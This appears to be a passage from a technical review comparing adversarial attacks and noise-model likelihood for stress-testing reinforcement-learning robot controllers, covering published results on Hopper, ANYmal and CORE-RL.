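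An attack's likelihood also depends on the noise model. If each quantity's errors have a step-to-step correlation of 0.9, a constant error of two standard deviations in all 11 quantities over 100 steps has a log density only about 137 nats below the maximum. An ordinary noise sequence is still about 550 nats below it, so the attack now has the higher density. The attack is still far from typical, because a high density at one sequence doesn't make sequences like it probable. An attack of the same size that reverses direction at every step is about 41,000 nats below the maximum.

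Even under independent noise, an attack that shifts each of the 11 quantities by one standard deviation lowers the log-likelihood by 5.5 nats per step relative to zero noise, exactly as much as a typical draw does. The attack therefore can't be distinguished from ordinary noise by its density, although every error points in the most harmful direction.

### The Hopper results of 2020

In 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three simulated robots and then corrupted the policies' observations. Each figure in the table below is the average reward over 50 episodes. The table includes one of the two variants of SA-PPO, their defended version of PPO.

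| Robot | Limit $\epsilon$ | Policy | No errors | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | SA-PPO | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | SA-PPO | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | PPO | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | SA-PPO | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

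For plain PPO on Hopper, random errors reduced the reward by 8 percent and the strongest attack reduced it by 77 percent. This difference is not very surprising, because random testing almost never produces errors like the attack's. If the 11 observation errors are drawn independently and uniformly within the limit, the chance that all of them fall in the last tenth before the limit, each in its harmful direction, is about five in $10^{15}$ at any one step.

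These attacks used gradients. Maximal action difference picks the permitted observation that changes the action most, much as the verifier in the taxiing study picked the image that moved the rudder most. Robust Sarsa first learns to predict how much future reward follows each action of the frozen policy, then searches for an observation that leads the policy to an action with low predicted reward. On Walker2d, maximal action difference left the reward at 4,469, compared with 4,480 under random errors, which shows that the error that changes one action most can be nearly harmless in a closed loop. Robust Sarsa cut the reward to 914.

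The defence trains the policy with a penalty on how much its actions change within the box. A theorem justifies this by limiting the loss of value to a constant times the largest such change. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward in one step, but no attack can reduce the value by more than 200 times that reward. The theorem is therefore useful only if no set of actions changes in probability by more than about one percentage point. The evidence that the defence works comes from the experiments, and in 2021 the learned attacker reduced the reward of policies with this defence further.

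These rewards aren't failure probabilities, so an average of 734 doesn't measure how often Hopper would fall in service. The limit of 0.075 isn't tied to a sensor either, since it applies to normalized readings, which are usually scaled by how much each quantity varies as the robot moves. If the sensor noise had a standard deviation of 0.0375 on that scale, an attack at the limit would lower the log-likelihood by 22 nats a step. With a standard deviation of 0.075, the attack would lower it no more than ordinary noise does.

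### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Later attacks build on the learned attacker. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes PA-AD, in which one part learns which wrong action to provoke and another calculates an observation error that provokes it. The first part chooses from a set no larger than the policy's set of actions, so the method can attack policies that receive whole images.

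*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Korkmaz, which found that leading agents trained against attacks in Atari games remained vulnerable to errors along directions that don't depend on the particular policy.

Measuring how well a defence works is also hard. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks policies with Robust Sarsa, PA-AD and SA-RL (another attacker trained by deep RL), and reports the lowest reward a policy earns under any of the three. Each attacker must be retrained for each policy, and its strength is sensitive to its training settings. A poorly tuned attacker therefore makes a policy look robust, much as an AST search with too small a penalty does. The experimenters attacked several trained agents and reported only the best result, so another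 training run of the same method could well do worse.

Researchers now also try to control the strength of attacks used in training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that errors compound over an episode, so a strong attack can make the task unsolvable and leave the policy nothing to learn from, while the policy learns little from a weak one. A noise model is one way to set the strength, but it may produce dangerous errors too rarely for the policy to learn from them.

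*Admissable* compares training with the most important sensor reading missing to training with random readings missing, on Hopper, Walker and Ant. Worst-case training performed better on all three when an adversary removed the most important reading, and random training performed catastrophically on Ant. But the comparison tests both methods in the same worst case. If sensors fail at random, average performance across all possible missing readings matters more, and the ranking could be different.

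### Four-legged robots

The most informative attack study for a stress tester used a real robot. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a learned walking controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller had helped win a DARPA competition in underground environments and rarely failed in the field. They trained an attacker to disturb three things:

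- the orientation that the controller receives from its state estimator, by up to 3 degrees in roll, pitch and yaw
- the velocity commands from the user, by up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 radians per second
- the forces on the feet, by up to 15 newtons, in simulation only.

The attack toppled the robot on flat ground in simulation when it combined orientation errors with commands. The real robot lost its balance in the same way under this attack, and the experimenters stopped the test before it hit the ground. When they scaled the orientation error down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in the real test.

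Orientation errors, commands, or forces alone never caused a fall, but any two together were enough. At these limits, this controller would have passed a stress test that disturbs only observations, although an observation error contributed to the fall.

The attacker's goal also mattered. When Shi and colleagues gave the attacker the reversed reward of the SA-MDP, it failed to make the robot fall. The controller's reward covers goals such as tracking the commanded speed and limiting torque. A fall ends the episode with a reward of zero, while bad walking continues to incur penalties, so the attacker did better by keeping the robot on its feet. Shi and colleagues replaced the reversed reward with a penalty for every step the robot survived, plus small rewards for tilting, shaking and overloading it. That goal is much closer to AST's failure event. A low reward under attack is therefore an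 unreliable sign of danger, and a policy can keep a high reward under a reward-minimizing attack and still be easy to topple.

The size of the errors is realistic, since motion-capture recordings on flat indoor ground showed estimation errors that peaked at almost 3 degrees. But the recordings don't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the risk of such a failure in operation is "non-negligible", because the fall also requires the errors to come at the right moments and to coincide with harmful commands. A tester could score the likelihood of the whole sequence by fitting a noise model to the recordings and a second model to logged commands.

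The study also compared the learned attacker with simpler tests on a basic walking controller. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while an attacker with the same force limit caused a fall every time. Separately, 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot with a joystick. Three succeeded, with average times of 4.0 to 11.5 seconds. A learned attacker took 1.4 seconds on average, even with its output limited to five changes per second to match the speed of human hands.

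Shi and colleagues then retrained the competition controller, giving each robot in training a 5 percent chance of facing the attacker. The retrained controller followed commands almost as accurately as before. A new attacker failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. This is stronger evidence of a repair than replaying the old attack would have been, but it depends on the new attacker being a good one.

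*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against PPO controllers for two four-legged robots, ANYmal and Aliengo. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacked ANYmal with a similar method. Both use a learned mask to help shape the disturbance, and both compare their attacks with uniform random noise. The second also compares its attack with several gradient-based ones. The first paper defines its fall rate as falls divided by control steps, so a low rate can still mean frequent falls. The controller acts 100 times a second, so a robot that falls once every ten seconds has a fall rate of 0.1 percent.

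### Random and bounded errors in CORE-RL

*CORE-RL*, published in October 2026, applies both random noise and what it calls bounded adversarial noise to its policies, with 10,000 episodes per setting. The failure rates below are for observation errors only. SafetyCar is a driving version of the goal task, and SafetyAnt is a walking task with a speed limit. TRPO-Lagrangian is like PPO-Lagrangian but uses TRPO instead of PPO.

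| Task and policy | No errors | Uniform noise, level 0.05 | Gaussian noise, level 0.05 | "Adversarial" noise, limit 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal, PPO | 10.6% | 25.5% | 29.0% | 10.6% |
| SafetyCar, PPO | 19.5% | 64.8% | 74.5% | 20.2% |
| SafetyAnt, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 3.1% |

These results can't show the worst case if both kinds of noise are measured on the same scale. If uniform noise at level 0.05 means errors of up to 0.05, a competent attacker limited to 0.06 could copy those errors and do at least as much harm. Yet the adversarial noise barely affected the two goal tasks.

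Two explanations seem likely, and both may apply. The paper scales its random noise to the full range of each observed quantity but describes the adversarial limit without such scaling, so 0.06 may be a much smaller error. The paper also describes no search for harmful errors, saying only that the adversarial perturbations are bounded and need no access to the policy's parameters or gradients.

Whether the errors are adversarial or Gaussian can change whether a policy is certified. *CORE-RL* certifies a policy if tests show with high confidence that its failure rate is at most 5 percent. On SafetyAnt, TRPO-Lagrangian passes in seven of the nine adversarial settings, which combine different limits on observation and action errors, but in only one of the nine Gaussian settings, the one with no noise. The bound on the failure rate covers only the method of generating errors used in the test,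 so it may not hold against a cleverer attacker with the same limits.

### When each method is the better choice

Likelihood is the wrong criterion if someone may tamper with the readings. An attacker who sends a drone false satellite signals doesn't draw them from the receiver's noise distribution, and has good reason to exploit failures that noise would never cause. A limit on the size of the changes, or on which sensors the attacker can reach, describes that threat better.

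Attacks are also useful for testing how a policy handles accidental errors when testers don't trust the noise model. A model that treats persistent errors as independent from one time step to the next can rank dangerous failures as the least likely, but an attack can still find them because it doesn't use those likelihoods. A proof that no errors within a limit cause a failure would hold for every noise distribution inside that limit.

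A proof that a policy is safe against all observation errors within a fixed limit may cover few episodes when the noise is unbounded. With Gaussian noise on 11 quantities over 100 steps, fewer than one episode in $10^{22}$ keeps all 1,100 errors within two standard deviations. To cover 99 percent of episodes, the limit has to be about 4.4 standard deviations for every quantity at every step. A policy proven safe within that limit would fail in at most 1 percent of episodes. But the limit also allows attacks whose log-likelihood is more than 100 nats per step below that of zero noise, and a policy could fail the proof because of them and still be safe in practice.

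Likelihood matters most when there are more failures than an engineering team can repair. If the team uses an adversarial attack, it can rank the failures found within the attack's permitted limits only by the damage they cause. Even a rough noise model also lets the team distinguish a fall that needs one modest error from a fall that needs 11 large ones. The team can use this distinction to decide what to fix first, but not to estimate risk.

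### Attacks with realistic limits

Several attacks already include part of a noise model. Shi and colleagues found that an unrestricted attacker swung its errors between the extremes, unlike the recorded estimation errors. They limited the change in error per time step to a tenth of the maximum, so an orientation error needs at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3 degrees. They also penalized the attacker's network weights, which made its output smoother. These rules exclude the sequences that would have the lowest density under a correlated noise model, but they don't rank the rest.

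*Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, charges its attacker a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every step at which it interferes. The paper's reason is that a rare attack is harder to detect, but the penalty also has a meaning in terms of likelihood. Suppose a sensor fault occurs independently at each step with probability $q$. Each additional faulty step then lowers the log-probability of the episode by

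$$\lambda = \log\frac{1-q}{q},$$

which is 4.6 nats for a fault rate of 1 percent. With that value, and with harm measured on a suitable scale, the attacker would prefer failures that need few faults to the same extent that an AST solver would. It would still treat all errors within the limit as equally likely once a fault has occurred. The study uses the attacks to train the robot's controller, not to rank its failures.

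*Illusory Attacks* (2022) goes furthest in making attacks look normal, with attacks designed to be statistically undetectable even when the errors are large. For example, suppose the toy lander always starts 3 m from the center, equally often on the left and on the right. When it starts on the right, an attacker reports the readings of a craft approaching from the left: 3 m to the left, then 2.4 m, then 1.92 m. When it starts on the left, the attacker does the reverse. The readings and actions then have exactly the same distribution as in normal landings, so no test on them alone could reveal the attack. But the policy steers the real craft away from the pad and lands it 5.7 m off-center.

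The error in this attack is a constant 6 m, which lowers the log-likelihood by 180 nats over ten steps compared with no error, if the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1 m. Readings can therefore look normal even when the noise that produced them is very unlikely. A detector has only the readings, while a noise model compares each reading with the true state, which the tester knows in simulation. Undetectability matters for accidents as well as attacks, because a monitor on the aircraft or robot can't catch a steady bias that resembles normal operation, although a second, independent sensor could.

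A tester can also combine the two goals by rewarding damage and subtracting a penalty for each nat of log-likelihood lost. With a penalty of zero, this is an unrestricted attack. In the toy lander, the errors in the best sequence grow toward landing in the same proportions at any positive penalty, and a higher penalty only makes them smaller. At a penalty of about 0.14 m of offset per nat, the craft only just fails, and the errors are those of the most likely failure. With a neural network, the failures may disappear suddenly as the penalty rises, so the tester would have to try several penalties and keep the most likely failure found.
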